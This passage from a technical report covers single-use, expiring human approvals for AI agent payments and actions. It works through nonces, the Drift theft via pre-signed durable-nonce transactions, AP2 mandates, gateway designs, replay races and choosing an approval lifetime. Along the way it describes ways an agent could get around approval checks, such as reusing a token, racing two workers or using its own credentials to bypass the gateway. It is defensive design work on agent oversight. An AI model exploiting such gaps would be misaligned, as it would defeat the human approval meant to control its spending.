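2. The person signs a transaction that contains the stored value in place of a recent block hash. Its first instruction replaces the stored value with a new one.
3. When the transaction runs, the value changes and the $500 moves. A second copy contains the old value, so it fails.
4. If nobody submits the transaction, it stays valid until someone changes the stored value. Only the holder of a designated key can do that, and this person need not be the one who signed the payment.

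Durable nonces keep single use and give up expiry. The table shows how the $500 payment fares under each design.

| Design | A copy arrives after the first has gone through | The message first arrives on Thursday | The person signs again after a lost reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum transaction | Fails | Pays, unless another transaction has taken its number | Safe if the new transaction has the same number |
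| Ethereum permit | Fails | Fails after the deadline | Safe if the new permit has the same nonce |
| Solana, recent block hash | Fails | Fails | May pay twice |
| Solana, durable nonce | Fails | Pays, unless someone has changed the stored value | Safe if the new transaction contains the same stored value |

The last column shows the blockchain form of the problem Xu and colleagues found in agents. A payment signed again with a new number passes the network's checks as a new payment. If the second attempt reuses the first one's number, only one of them can succeed.

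On Solana, the short window offers another way to avoid paying twice. Once the first transaction's hash is too old, that transaction can no longer go through. The agent's software can wait until then, look for the payment on the blockchain and ask for a new signature only if it isn't there. This doesn't work with a durable nonce, because the transaction doesn't expire with time.

### The Drift loss

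On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange built on Solana. Drift said the operation involved "durable nonce accounts to pre-sign transactions that delayed execution" (The Hacker News, 2026). It also said that the attackers did not exploit a flaw in its programs and that there was no evidence they had stolen the recovery phrases that protect its keys.

Drift had given administrative control to a council of five people, any two of whom could approve a change. The blockchain security company BlockSec (2026) found that the attackers used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign transactions in advance. These transactions would hand over control of the exchange, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were to run weeks after the members signed.

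Nothing was replayed in this case. As far as these accounts show, the approvals named the transactions that later ran, so they would have been single-use and tied to specific actions. But the signers did not understand what they were approving, and their approvals did not expire. BlockSec points out that a block hash's usual short lifetime would have been an implicit safeguard.

With ordinary transactions, which expire, the attackers would have had to use each signature within about a minute and a half, so they could not have quietly collected approvals and saved them for a day they chose. The council would also have had no old approvals outstanding on 1 April. But expiry alone would not have corrected the misleading requests, and a 90-second window might not have prevented the theft, since an attacker who can deceive two people can try to deceive them at the same time.

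An organization that needs days to collect signatures can still set an expiry time. Its system can store each member's decision in an approval record with a deadline, show every member which decisions are outstanding, and prepare the short-lived transaction only after enough members have agreed.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, are now developing it. Its approvals are signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

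If the person is present, they approve a closed mandate, which is ordinary transaction signing. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* specifies that a closed payment mandate names the payee, the exact amount and the payment method, and contains a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed. The hash ties the approval to a particular order, which closes the gap that Finextra found in the European rules.

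If the person will be away, they sign an open mandate, which sets conditions for purchases the agent has yet to find and contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, its software signs a closed mandate with the matching private key and presents both mandates. The companies involved check that the closed mandate meets the conditions in the open one.

For the firm's supplier, an open payment mandate could contain these conditions:

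- **Payee:** only this supplier.
- **Amount:** at most $500 per payment.
- **Recurrence:** weekly, with at most two payments.
- **Budget:** $1,000 in total.
- **Execution date:** between Monday and the end of next week.
- **Expiry time:** the moment after which the mandate itself is invalid.

The expiry time on an AP2 mandate is optional. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task, and the example mandates in the documentation last one hour. A mandate without an expiry time stays valid indefinitely, much like a transaction signed with a durable nonce. Software that accepts mandates for risky payments should refuse any that lack an expiry time.

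The specification also forbids using one open mandate for several purchases. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This is a sensible way to handle a lost reply, because the agent cannot treat silence as failure. But the rule works only if the agent obeys it, and the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that releases the payment should therefore keep its own record of the open mandates it has already honoured.

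### A budget needs a running total

A signed mandate is fixed data, so it can state a budget of $1,000 but cannot show how much the agent has spent. The AP2 documentation says that to check a budget, the software must keep a running total and add each approved amount to it.

In October 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?* reported a test of the budget check in AP2's reference software. It found that a budget is cumulative only if the integrator, the company that builds AP2 into its product, stores past use and adds it up. Otherwise, the check compares each payment with the full budget, so two payments that are each below the limit both pass even if their sum exceeds it.

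Under the firm's $1,000 budget, a third payment of $500 would pass just as the first did, and so would a thirtieth if the recurrence limit has no stored count either. The researchers class this as a matter for integrators rather than a break in the signed mandate. That is fair, but the budget is still misleading, because a person who signs a mandate with a $1,000 budget will reasonably believe they can lose at most $1,000.

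At least one integrator, a small vendor called Farigate whose software checks agents' mandates, has yet to build the running total. According to its documentation, the software records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence, and enforcing them is future work.

In the AP2 documentation, the recurrence check passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences". That count must include the payment under review, because if a developer counts only earlier payments, a limit of two allows three. The documentation also gives payment amounts in cents but shows a budget of $1,000 as 1000.00, so the software has to convert one of them before adding.

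In these tests, AP2 rejected every attempt to change the approved payee or amount. However, a sample approval screen displays the payee's name, while the mandate is tied to the payee's identifier, so two payees with the same name would look identical to the person approving the payment. Passkeys, the sign-in keys stored on phones and computers, do not solve this, because the device signs the data without displaying it and the person sees only what the web page shows.

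### Paying one request at a time with x402

AP2's documentation includes a sample that pays through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025 for payments between programs. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, and the agent repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.

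In the basic version for Ethereum-style networks, the signed message specifies the payer, the payee, the exact amount, a start time, an end time and a random nonce. The token's contract moves the money only between those times and only if the payer has not used that nonce before. Unlike a permit, this message moves the money itself, so the end time limits when the transfer can happen. The firm's payment would fail on Thursday, and a second copy on Monday would fail too. Because the nonces are random, several payments can be pending without blocking one another, whereas Ethereum's numbered transactions can block those behind them.

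Each signed payment message covers a single payment and contains no budget or recurrence limit, so any overall limit has to be in the wallet software. That software often signs without a person's approval, and the signature then proves only that the wallet released the money. A developer who wants a person's approval has to obtain it before the wallet signs and ensure that each approval produces only one signature, even if a reply is lost.

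### Signing actions other than payments

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies the same idea to any agent action. *Approve What, Exactly?* rated the toolkit the strongest outside design it tested. The toolkit's digest covers the whole action instead of just an amount and a payee, and each approval can be used only once.

The tests did find a problem with decimal numbers. The toolkit writes them in Python's format, and three of five sample values would produce a different digest in a checker that follows the common standard. The checker would then refuse a legitimate action, which is safer than accepting an altered one but would still delay the firm's payment. Writing amounts as whole cents, as AP2 does for payments, avoids the problem, since $500 becomes 50000 in any programming language.

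## Issuing an approval and checking it once

Each payment scheme in use today omits an expiry time, the invoice number or a count of past payments from its approvals. A developer building approvals for an agent can record all three. When the agent presents an approval, the approving system checks every field, and the last check also marks the approval as used. That last check needs the most care because several copies of the software may run it at the same moment.

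### Creating the record

The approving system should fill in the record itself. An agent that could set the expiry time or the use budget could give itself a year and a hundred payments. For the firm's $500 transfer, the system would work as follows:

1. The agent's software submits the transfer. The approving system replaces any reference such as "the supplier's default account" with the actual account number and writes the transfer out in a fixed format.
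2. It computes the action digest from that text and looks up the firm's policy to see who may approve the payment. It then stores a pending record with a new identifier and a new nonce.
3. It shows the person the transfer as stored, not as the agent describes it.
4. If the person agrees, their phone signs the contents of the record, including how long the approval will last. The system verifies the signature and checks that this person may approve the payment.
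5. The system adds the issue and expiry times and changes the record's status from "pending" to "approved".

The text from step 1 might look like this:

```
{"amount_cents":50000,"currency":"USD","invoice":"INV-117","payee_account":"40017","tool":"transfer"}
```

The digest is the SHA-256 hash of this line. Reordering the details or adding spaces would change the digest, so every program that computes one has to use the same format. The UT Austin lecture also includes preconditions in the approved text, such as that a make-up quiz may go out only if it is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. The firm could add a precondition that the invoice must be open.

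The finished record contains these fields:

| Field | Value for the $500 transfer | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | apr-2041 | A fresh token starts a fresh count, so one decision pays twice |
| Approver | The finance manager, with the key on file for their phone | The agent, or an employee with no authority over payments, approves the transfer |
| Action digest | SHA-256 of the text above | The agent gets approval for $500 and sends $5,000 |
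| Nonce | 128 random bits | An old signature for an identical transfer passes as a new one |
| Issue time | Monday 09:00:00 | The checker cannot enforce a maximum lifetime |
| Expiry time | Monday 09:15:00 | The stalled payment goes through on Thursday |
| Use budget | 1 | The checker has no number at which to stop |
| Intended recipient | The firm's live payment service | A second service, with its own list of used approvals, accepts this one too |
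| Session | Run 88 of the bill-paying agent | Another agent finds the approval in a log and uses it |
| Policy version | Payment policy, version 12 | The firm starts requiring two approvers at 09:05, but one person's approval still passes |

The system also keeps the status, which changes when the agent uses the approval and so can't be part of what the person signs.

The identifier refers to the person's decision and stays the same across all tokens the system issues for it, so the system can count uses per decision. The nonce ties a signature or a token to one exchange. A fresh identifier can serve both purposes if the person's phone signs it, so the formal model in *Approve What, Exactly?* omits the nonce. A separate nonce is needed when one decision can produce several tokens.

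*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed record with most of these fields. The policy field holds a hash of the exact rules, so an approval collected under one version of the rules fails under another, even if the policy's name hasn't changed. The field for the intended recipient is easy to forget. Version 10 of the paper mentioned it in the summary but left it out of the example record, and version 11 added it.

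Designers also differ on when an approval's lifetime should start. In Schrock's example, the system sets the start and expiry times 15 minutes apart when it sends the request. The approver signs after 3 minutes and 35 seconds, which leaves less than 11 and a half minutes for the action. CIBA has the same weakness.

*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), a proposed format for approvals signed on a phone, has the phone set the issue and expiry times when the person signs. Time spent deciding therefore doesn't shorten the approval's lifetime, but a compromised phone could set an expiry time years away, so *OASNT* requires the checker to enforce its own maximum lifetime. In the procedure above, the person signs the approval's length, 15 minutes, and the approving system sets the times. This prevents both the loss of time to deciding and an expiry time years away, provided the checker confirms that the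 two times are 15 minutes apart.

### Nonces, timestamps and counters

A valid signature shows who approved a transfer, but not when. To tell whether an approval is recent, a checker can issue a nonce for the person's phone to sign, compare a signed timestamp with its own clock, or require each approval to carry the next number in a sequence. Computer scientists studied the trade-offs between these methods long before AI agents, while designing ways for computers to agree on secret keys.

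In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which a trusted server gives two computers a shared key. The computer requesting the key includes a nonce in its request, and the server repeats the nonce in its reply to show that the reply is new. The other computer receives the key in a message without a nonce of its own. In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out that someone who had obtained an old key could pass it off to that computer as new, and they proposed adding timestamps.

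The same flaw can affect approvals, because a nonce proves freshness only to whoever chose it. If the agent supplied the nonce for the $500 transfer, it could supply one from an old signed approval. The approving system would detect this only if it had stored every nonce it received.

Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, builds on both papers and relies on timestamps. Its servers commonly allow clocks to differ by up to five minutes. A copied message that arrives within those five minutes would still pass the timestamp check, so a server also keeps a list of recent messages and refuses repeats.

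| Proof of freshness | What the checker needs | Drawback for agent approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce from the checker | Memory of the nonces it has issued | It must send the nonce to the person's device before they sign |
| Timestamp | A clock close to the signer's, plus memory of recent approvals to catch repeats | A wrong or dishonest clock defeats it |
| Counter | Only the last number accepted, but approvals must arrive in strict order | One stalled approval blocks or cancels others |

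Counters, such as Ethereum's transaction numbers, need the least memory, but their strict order suits agents badly because agents often work on several tasks at once. Suppose the person approves the rent as number 41 and the supplier's invoice as number 42, and the agent is ready to pay the supplier first. If the checker accepts only the next number, the agent can't pay the supplier until it has paid the rent. If the checker accepts any number higher than the last one used, the agent can pay the supplier, but it can then never use the rent approval.

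Schrock does not accept a timestamp alone as proof of freshness. Version 12 of the proposal adds that a signer's own timestamp cannot show that they signed before somebody stole their key, since the thief can put any time on a signature. Proving the order of events requires an independent witness.

A nonce from the checker is the best fit for agent approvals. The approving system has to contact the person anyway, so including a nonce in the request adds almost no work. Schrock requires the nonce to have at least 128 random bits. A system that issued 20 such nonces a second for a year would have less than one chance in a billion trillion of repeating one. The approval still needs an expiry time, which also lets the checker eventually delete old entries.

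### The check, step by step

When the agent's software presents apr-2041 along with a transfer, the checker goes through these steps and refuses the transfer if any of them fails:

1. Find the record by its identifier.
2. Verify the signature with the key on file for the approver. A key that arrives with the approval proves nothing, because anyone can create a key and sign with it.
3. Confirm that the approver still has authority over this kind of payment and that the policy version is current.
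4. Confirm that the record names this payment service and the session that is asking.
5. Compute the digest of the transfer about to run and compare it with the digest in the record.
6. Confirm that the approval has started, has not expired and does not exceed the maximum lifetime.
7. Consume the approval.
8. Run the transfer.

In step 5, the checker has to use its own copy of the transfer details. Thallapelly warns that a checker that takes them from the token only confirms that the token is internally consistent.

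Sometimes the checker can't complete a step, for instance because the policy database doesn't respond. Schrock gives this case its own result, "indeterminate". The transfer still doesn't run, but the agent's software can tell an outage from a refusal and retry the check later without bothering the person.

The checker must mark an approval token's nonce as used only after the token passes every other check. Otherwise, as Thallapelly explains, someone who saw the token in transit could send a damaged copy first. The copy would fail the signature check, but the nonce would already be marked as used, so the checker would refuse the genuine token when it arrived.

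The checker also has to consume the approval before it makes the transfer. If it paid first and recorded the use afterwards, it could pay again on the same approval before the use was recorded. The drawback is that a crash between steps 7 and 8 leaves a used approval and no payment.

### When two workers read the same record

A busy service runs several workers, which are copies of the same program taking jobs from one queue. Suppose a network fault puts the $500 transfer in the queue twice, and each worker handles step 7 by reading the status and then writing a new one:

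| Time | Worker A | Worker B | Status in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:01:00.000 | Reads "approved" | | approved |
| 09:01:00.002 | | Reads "approved" | approved |
| 09:01:00.004 | Writes "consumed" | | consumed |
| 09:01:00.006 | | Writes "consumed" | consumed |
| 09:01:00.010 | Pays $500 | Pays $500 | consumed |

Both workers followed the rule to pay only if the approval is unused. Worker B read the status two milliseconds before worker A changed it, and nothing required worker B to check again. Afterwards the record looks normal, with one approval marked as consumed. The developer may never see the fault in testing, because it appears only when two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other.

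The remedy is to send the database one instruction that contains both the condition and the change:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'consumed'
WHERE id = 'apr-2041'
  AND status = 'approved'
  AND expires_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP;
```

The database reports how many records it changed. The worker may pay if that number is one and must refuse if it is zero. When both workers send the instruction at once, the database runs one and makes the other wait. By the time it runs the second, the status is "consumed", so the condition fails and the database reports zero. Under stricter settings, some databases return an error instead, and the worker must refuse then too.

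The instruction repeats the expiry check because the approval could expire between steps 6 and 7. If the person withdraws the approval just before the update runs, the status becomes "revoked" and the update changes nothing.

The program must check how many records the update changed. A database does not treat "zero records changed" as an error, so a program that skips this check will make the payment every time. A lock inside the program can coordinate workers only on the same machine. Every worker must also send the update to the same authoritative database, not to separate copies that synchronize later.

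When an approval's budget is above one, each permitted payment can have its own entry, such as apr-2041/1 or apr-2041/2. Each token includes the ID of its entry, and the worker consumes that entry with the same kind of update.

Chio, an open-source program that decides which tool calls an agent may make, has a programming interface that makes the race easy to introduce. One function checks whether a token has been consumed, and another records its consumption. A developer who calls them one after the other gets the sequence in the table, unless the second function also refuses duplicates. The interface defines an error for an already used token, and according to a comment in the code, a database-backed version should make the check inside the transaction, which is a group of steps that the database treats as one. A single "consume" function that returns yes or no would be harder to misuse.

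### Why a signed token cannot enforce single use

A signed token can carry the approver, the digest and the expiry time, but it cannot show whether somebody has used it. The token doesn't change when the bank pays, so if it is valid at 09:01:00, an exact copy will still pass the signature check a second later. The self-contained authorization codes that some OAuth developers wanted have the same limitation.

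Schrock reports that a formal model of the proposal without the consumption step allowed the same approval to be used twice. *Approve What, Exactly?* found the same in a formal model of its own design, even though the signatures and the link to the exact action still held.

The store of used tokens must also cover every place where a token would work. Schrock therefore promises single use only among checkers that share one store, and says that verifying a token offline cannot prove that nobody else has used it. For this reason, the token should name its intended recipient. If it names one payment service and all others refuse it, only that service has to record its use. A payment service can't allow the brief reuse that some login services tolerate.

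### How long to remember a used approval

When the approving system checks its own records, it can use the same clock to set the expiry time and to check whether it has passed. If the bank checks a signed token instead, the bank's clock may differ from the one used to set the token's times, so the bank may need to allow some leeway.

A difference between the clocks can cause errors at either end of the approval's life. If the issuer's clock is ahead of the bank's, a new token appears to the bank to be dated in the future. Fett and colleagues note that a difference of even a few hundred milliseconds can make a server refuse a valid message. Under FAPI 2.0, an authorization server must accept signed messages dated up to 10 seconds ahead of its own clock and must reject those dated more than 60 seconds ahead. Developers may choose a cutoff between those limits, and some groups of companies found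 that they needed 30 seconds. FAPI 2.0 sets the upper limit because developers who keep running into clock errors might otherwise switch off the check.

FAPI's 10 and 60 seconds apply only to messages dated in the future, and don't extend expiry. Thallapelly recommends accepting tokens dated up to 5 seconds ahead and allows no leeway after expiry. Chio allows no leeway at either end, so a token from a phone whose clock runs two seconds fast will fail until Chio's clock reaches the time on the token.

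Leeway after expiry also determines how long the bank must remember used identifiers. Suppose the bank allows 60 seconds, and the $500 token expires at 09:15:00. The agent uses the token at 09:01, and the bank deletes its record of the identifier at 09:15:00 because the token has expired. If a copy arrives at 09:15:30, it is within the leeway and the bank has no record of earlier use, so the bank pays the supplier another $500. To prevent this, the bank must keep the record until 09:16:00, the expiry time plus the leeway.

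The list stays small. With 20 approvals a second, a 15-minute lifetime and 60 seconds of leeway, it holds at most

20 × (900 + 60) = 19,200 entries.

That assumes the agents use every approval immediately. Entries for approvals used later spend less time on the list. At a thousand bytes each, 19,200 entries take about 19 megabytes, so storage is no reason to skip single use. With the same leeway, the two-minute lifetime that Thallapelly suggests would need 3,600 entries, and a one-hour lifetime would need 73,200.

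If an approval had no expiry time, its entry would have to be kept forever. Chio avoids this by refusing any token with a lifetime of more than one hour and keeping each entry for an hour, so no token can outlast its entry. This fixed period is safe only because Chio allows no leeway on token times. With the same one-hour limit, a checker that accepts tokens dated up to 10 seconds in the future, and accepts them for up to 60 seconds after they expire, would have to keep each entry for an hour and 70 seconds after use. It is simpler to store each token's expiry time with its entry and keep the entry until that time plus the leeway.

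If the bank loses the list, every unexpired token becomes usable again. The Kerberos standard requires a server in this position to refuse all requests until the period it allows for clock differences has passed. The bank could instead refuse only tokens issued before the loss or within a few seconds after it, to allow for clock differences, and ask the people who gave those approvals to approve again. To do this, it needs each token's issue time.

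Losing data is less dangerous for an approving system that looks up its own records. Without the record for apr-2041, it finds no approval and refuses the payment. Restoring an old backup is more dangerous, because a backup from 09:00:30 would still show the approval as unused.

### Agent Step-Up

In October 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?* presented a complete design called Agent Step-Up (ASU). It places a gateway between the agent and anything with consequences. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control. In the firm's case, the gateway, not the agent, would hold the bank credentials.

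1. The agent's software sends the $500 transfer to the gateway. The gateway writes it in a standard form, computes the digest and consults its policy, which allows the transfer, denies it or requires approval.
2. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the transfer and gives the agent only an identifier.
3. The person opens the gateway's page on their phone and sees the details taken from the stored transfer. If they agree, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge.
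4. The gateway verifies the signature and marks the approval as approved.
5. The agent's software returns with the identifier. In one indivisible step, the gateway changes the status from approved to consumed, and then it runs the transfer it stored in step 2.

The challenge is a hash of several named fields:

challenge = SHA-256(label, action digest, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest)

The label marks the signature as an ASU approval. The grant digest is empty unless the person ticks a box to allow similar actions later. Naming each field keeps the values distinct. If the software only joined them together, identifier "12" with nonce "3" would give the same text as identifier "1" with nonce "23", and one signature would be valid for both.

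ASU includes the session and the issue and expiry times in the text it hashes to make the action digest, so the signature covers them even though the challenge does not list them. Two requests for the same transfer therefore have different digests if the gateway created them at different times. A system built this way needs something else, such as the invoice number, to recognize a second request for a payment it has already made.

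Running the stored transfer is ASU's main advantage over a design that only compares digests. After approval, the agent's software only needs to send the identifier, so it cannot change the amount. If it sends the details again and they differ, the gateway refuses and runs nothing.

This protection depends on the gateway being the only route to the bank. An agent with its own copy of the bank password could bypass the approval process. For services that do their own checking, ASU can instead issue a short-lived signed token containing the digest, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a single-use identifier. The service then has to keep its own list of used identifiers.

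### OASNT and EP Authorization Receipts

Thallapelly's OASNT and Schrock's EP Authorization Receipts are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless updated. Version 02 of OASNT is dated 15 August 2026, and version 12 of the receipts draft is dated a day later. Both are individual proposals, not standards. The "Standards Track" label at the top of each is only the status its author hopes it will reach.

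OASNT packs the approval into one token, signed by a key in the phone's secure hardware. The token contains separate digests of the action and of the text that the phone displayed. It can also contain a fingerprint of the exact web request, so that an approval for one address on the bank's server doesn't work at another. The draft suggests that a token last no more than 120 seconds. Developers can test their own software with the draft's sample tokens that a correct checker must refuse, including an expired one and a reused one.

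OASNT has no way to revoke a token. Thallapelly argues that a single-use token that expires in two minutes doesn't need one. That is reasonable, but an organization that extends the lifetime to a day would need to add revocation. OASNT also has no field for the intended recipient, and it leaves coordination between separate checkers to other software. Two services that recognize the same phone and offer the same action could each accept the token once.

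The base OASNT draft also does not limit how many tokens can come from one decision. A companion draft, *OASNT-ENFORCE* (Thallapelly, 2026), adds an optional ledger for sets of tokens that share one human confirmation. Developers who use OASNT for payments should treat a record of this kind as essential to prevent semantic replay.

Schrock's format is more elaborate and suits organizations that need several approvers or an audit trail. Each approver signs a separate record with its own nonce, and all the records for one attempt share a random value. Suppose the $500 transfer needs two approvers. One agrees on Monday, the attempt lapses, and the other agrees to a new attempt on Tuesday. The shared value differs between the two attempts, so nobody can combine Monday's signature with Tuesday's.

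The signed approvals form a bundle that the agent's software presents before the action. According to Schrock, the bundle is only evidence, so verifying it neither permits the payment nor consumes the approval. If an authorization server accepts the bundle and issues a permission, it must tie the bundle to that one permission. If the same bundle arrives again, the server may return the same permission but may not create another. The service that makes the payment must still consume the permission in its own database. The system then issues a final receipt, which an auditor can verify later without contacting anyone.

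The draft also separates three levels of enforcement. In the strongest, the payment service itself verifies the approval and refuses to pay without it. In the middle level, software between the agent and the bank does this, but whoever controls that software can bypass the check. In the weakest, the agent acts regardless and the receipts serve only as a record. Schrock requires each receipt to state its level, although the draft's sample software did not yet do this as of version 11. Anyone assessing an approval system can check which level it uses, because a valid receipt at the weakest level does not mean that anything could have stopped the agent.

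## Choosing how long an approval lasts

The $500 approval has lasted fifteen minutes so far because the UT Austin lecture uses that figure in its example. Whether fifteen minutes is a good choice depends on how fast the facts behind the payment change, how much a wrong payment costs and how much trouble it is to ask the person again. A developer also has to know which period the number limits, because approval software usually has several time limits and developers tend to call them all timeouts.

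### Four periods and their checks

| Period | What it limits | Setting for the $500 transfer | When the software checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response window | How long the request waits for an answer | Until 17:00 the same day | When the person answers |
| Approval lifetime | How long a yes may wait before the action starts | 15 minutes | When it consumes the approval |
| Run limit | How long the action may run | 2 minutes | While the action runs |
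| Permission term | How long a standing permission lasts | None, since the approval covers one transfer | Every time the agent acts under the permission |

To enforce the response window, the software must check the time when an answer arrives. A timer alone is not enough, because it is lost if the program crashes. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design document for software that runs AI agents and connects them to chat apps, therefore specifies that each deadline is stored in a database and that timers only wake the waiting program. Whenever someone opens or answers a request, the software compares the stored deadline with its own clock, and an answer at exactly the deadline is too late. Chio's *approval.rs*, the source file that handles that program's approvals, likewise treats a token as expired at exactly its expiry time.

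Cloudflare's Code Mode runs code written by a model and pauses it before risky calls. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, paused runs don't expire by themselves, so a request can wait forever unless the developer schedules a maintenance job to reject old runs.

The approval lifetime matters only until the action starts. If the approval expires at 09:15 and the transfer begins at 09:14:59, the software should let it finish, since stopping a payment halfway may do more harm than completing it. A long job needs a separate run limit. OpenClaw, for example, interrupts a run that uses up its time budget and cleans up before releasing its place to other work. If one approval covers several steps, the software should check the run limit before starting each one, because it is safest to stop between steps.

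The permission term applies when the person has agreed to more than one action. Microsoft's *RM570434* (2026), a roadmap entry for its agent-building product Copilot Studio, describes a request that a person can approve, approve for the session, or deny. Someone who approves for the session gives permission until the session ends, and they may not know when that will be.

Confusing these periods can leave an approval based on old facts even when every deadline is met. *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026) describes a Microsoft sample in which an agent analyses a fault in a live system at 2 AM and an engineer approves the repair plan at 9 AM. The workflow continues as soon as the engineer approves, but by then the analysis is seven hours old. The request expires after 72 hours, so an engineer who answers just before the deadline approves a plan that is almost three days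 old. The sample has no separate limit on the age of the analysis.

A long response window is safe only if the software rereads the facts when the person opens the request. Otherwise, the approval's lifetime should start when the software last read the facts, not when the person clicks approve.

### A rule for the approval lifetime

Under the following rule, an approval expires when the risk of acting on it outweighs the burden of asking again. The rule is an illustration written for this report, not an industry standard.

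It needs three quantities:

- λ is the rate at which relevant changes arrive, such as one every 30 days. A change is relevant if it would make the person refuse.
- L is the loss from acting after such a change.
- c is the cost of asking again, including the person's time and the delay.

If changes arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one has happened by the time the approval reaches age t is 1 − e^(−λt). Acting without asking therefore costs L(1 − e^(−λt)) on average, while asking costs c. Acting is worthwhile as long as

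L(1 − e^(−λt)) < c

The two sides are equal at the age T where e^(−λT) = 1 − c/L. Taking logarithms gives the approval lifetime:

T = −ln(1 − c/L) / λ

When c is much smaller than L, the lifetime is roughly c/(λL), so doubling either the possible loss L or the rate of change λ halves it.

If a second look at the firm's payment costs $2 of the finance manager's time and a wrong payment loses the full $500, c/L is 0.004. The approval should therefore expire when the chance of a relevant change reaches 0.4%. That is after about 2.9 hours if changes happen once every 30 days on average, or about 6 minutes if they happen once a day. The lecture's fifteen minutes would be right for one change every 2.6 days.

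The firm can estimate its own rate from past invoices. If invoices stay open for 20 days and one in ten changes in a way that matters during that time, the rate is about one change in 190 days, and the rule gives a lifetime of about 18 hours. A fifteen-minute lifetime is far stricter but costs very little, because the firm pays the $2 only when the agent is late, and the agent normally pays within seconds. If one payment in a hundred stalls for more than fifteen minutes, the shorter lifetime costs about two cents per payment, which is reasonable for protection against the risks that the rule leaves out.

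### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that the manager will notice the change when asked again. If they notice only half of all changes, asking again prevents only half the expected loss, and the break-even lifetime for one change in 30 days doubles to 5.8 hours. The lifetime doubles because asking is less useful, not because the old approval is safer, so improving the request is better than asking less often. The request could show, for example, that the supplier's account number has changed since the manager approved the payment at 09:00.

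Automatic checks help more. Suppose the software confirms just before paying that the invoice is still open and the account hasn't changed. If this catches nine in ten relevant changes, only the remaining tenth counts towards λ, and the limit rises from 2.9 hours to 29.

Changes also don't happen at a steady rate. In the online marketplace that Shraga and colleagues simulated, 76% of verdicts would have changed after eight steps if the rate of the first step had continued. About a third had, probably in part because some changed back. In a firm, changes cluster in working hours, so the facts behind an approval given on Friday evening may hardly change until Monday morning and then change quickly. If the firm knows when a change will happen, such as a nightly update of supplier records, it can set approvals to expire before then.

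An attacker can choose when to act. Someone who can see the approval and edit the supplier's details can change them one second later, and an average rate doesn't capture that risk. The defence is to approve the actual account number and check the facts again before paying. Expiry still limits how long the attacker can wait, a limit that was missing in the Drift theft.

The rule also works only if the loss L is finite. If L rises to $1 million, while the $2 and the rate of one change in 30 days stay the same, the lifetime falls to about five seconds. If an agent is about to delete something that nobody can restore, there may be no sensible figure for L. The agent should then finish its preparation before asking, so that the action can start as soon as the person says yes, and the software should repeat its checks at that moment.

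The hardest quantity to estimate is c. Two dollars covers the manager's time but not the effect on their attention. If one more request causes $3 of damage by making them read the others less carefully, asking costs $5 and the lifetime rises from 2.9 to 7.2 hours. The $3 is a guess, but leaving this cost out makes short lifetimes look cheaper than they are. Tired reviewers also notice fewer changes, which further weakens the case for asking again.

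For most payments, a developer should use the formula to estimate the lifetime to the right order of magnitude, compare that estimate with how long the agent normally takes to start, and choose a lifetime that only a stalled agent will exceed.

### Lifetimes in agent software

Most time limits in published software are response windows, which set how long a person has to answer a request. In OpenClaw, a request to run a command expires after 30 minutes by default. An example for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also allows 30 minutes for two people to approve deletions and changes to live systems. Chio's requests expire after an hour by default.

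At the short end, a Microsoft Agent Framework sample in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) gives the user five seconds to approve a simulated share purchase. The timeout is deliberately short because the sample was written for a live demonstration. At the long end, Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals in business workflows that may wait for months or years. Its example, an expense claim, times out after seven days so that the workflow doesn't wait indefinitely.

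Microsoft's products differ widely in how long they wait for an approval. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that an agent hosted in its Foundry service "can pause indefinitely" for a reply. The developer has to add any timeout. Power Automate, which automates office workflows, lets a workflow wait 28 days for an approval. Privileged Identity Management, where employees request temporary administrator roles, gives approvers 24 hours, and customers can't change this limit.

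| Software | Limit | Period | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Bruno's sample | 5 seconds per attempt | Response window | Suits a live demonstration |
| OpenClaw | 30 minutes by default | Response window | None stated |
| Chio, requests | 1 hour by default | Response window | None stated |
| Chio, tokens | At most 1 hour | Approval lifetime | No token may outlast the record of its use |
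| Sattiraju's sample | 72 hours | Response window | None for the exact figure, but sign-off may take days |
| Cloudflare's expense example | 7 days | Response window | Stops endless waiting |

Only Chio's limit on tokens governs how long an approval stays valid, and it is based on how long the checker's records let it detect reuse, not on how long a payment or a deletion remains a good idea. FAPI's 60-second limit on authorization codes has a different basis, since it covers a quick exchange between computers. Before copying any of these numbers, a developer should check that it limits the same period and was set to solve the same problem.

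Ripple's *Configurable Approval Timeouts* announces that customers using the company's digital currency wallet software can choose a window of 5 minutes to 24 hours for responding to an approval request, instead of a fixed 60 minutes. Customers had told Ripple that different operations needed different windows, and the company suggests 5 to 30 minutes for time-sensitive trading. The same argument applies to how long an approval lasts once granted. A firm that uses one agent to pay invoices, change passwords and delete old files should set a lifetime for each kind of action.

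### Events that end an approval early

Some events should end an approval before it expires. The main ones are the agent's session ending, a policy change, the approver losing authority, and revocation.

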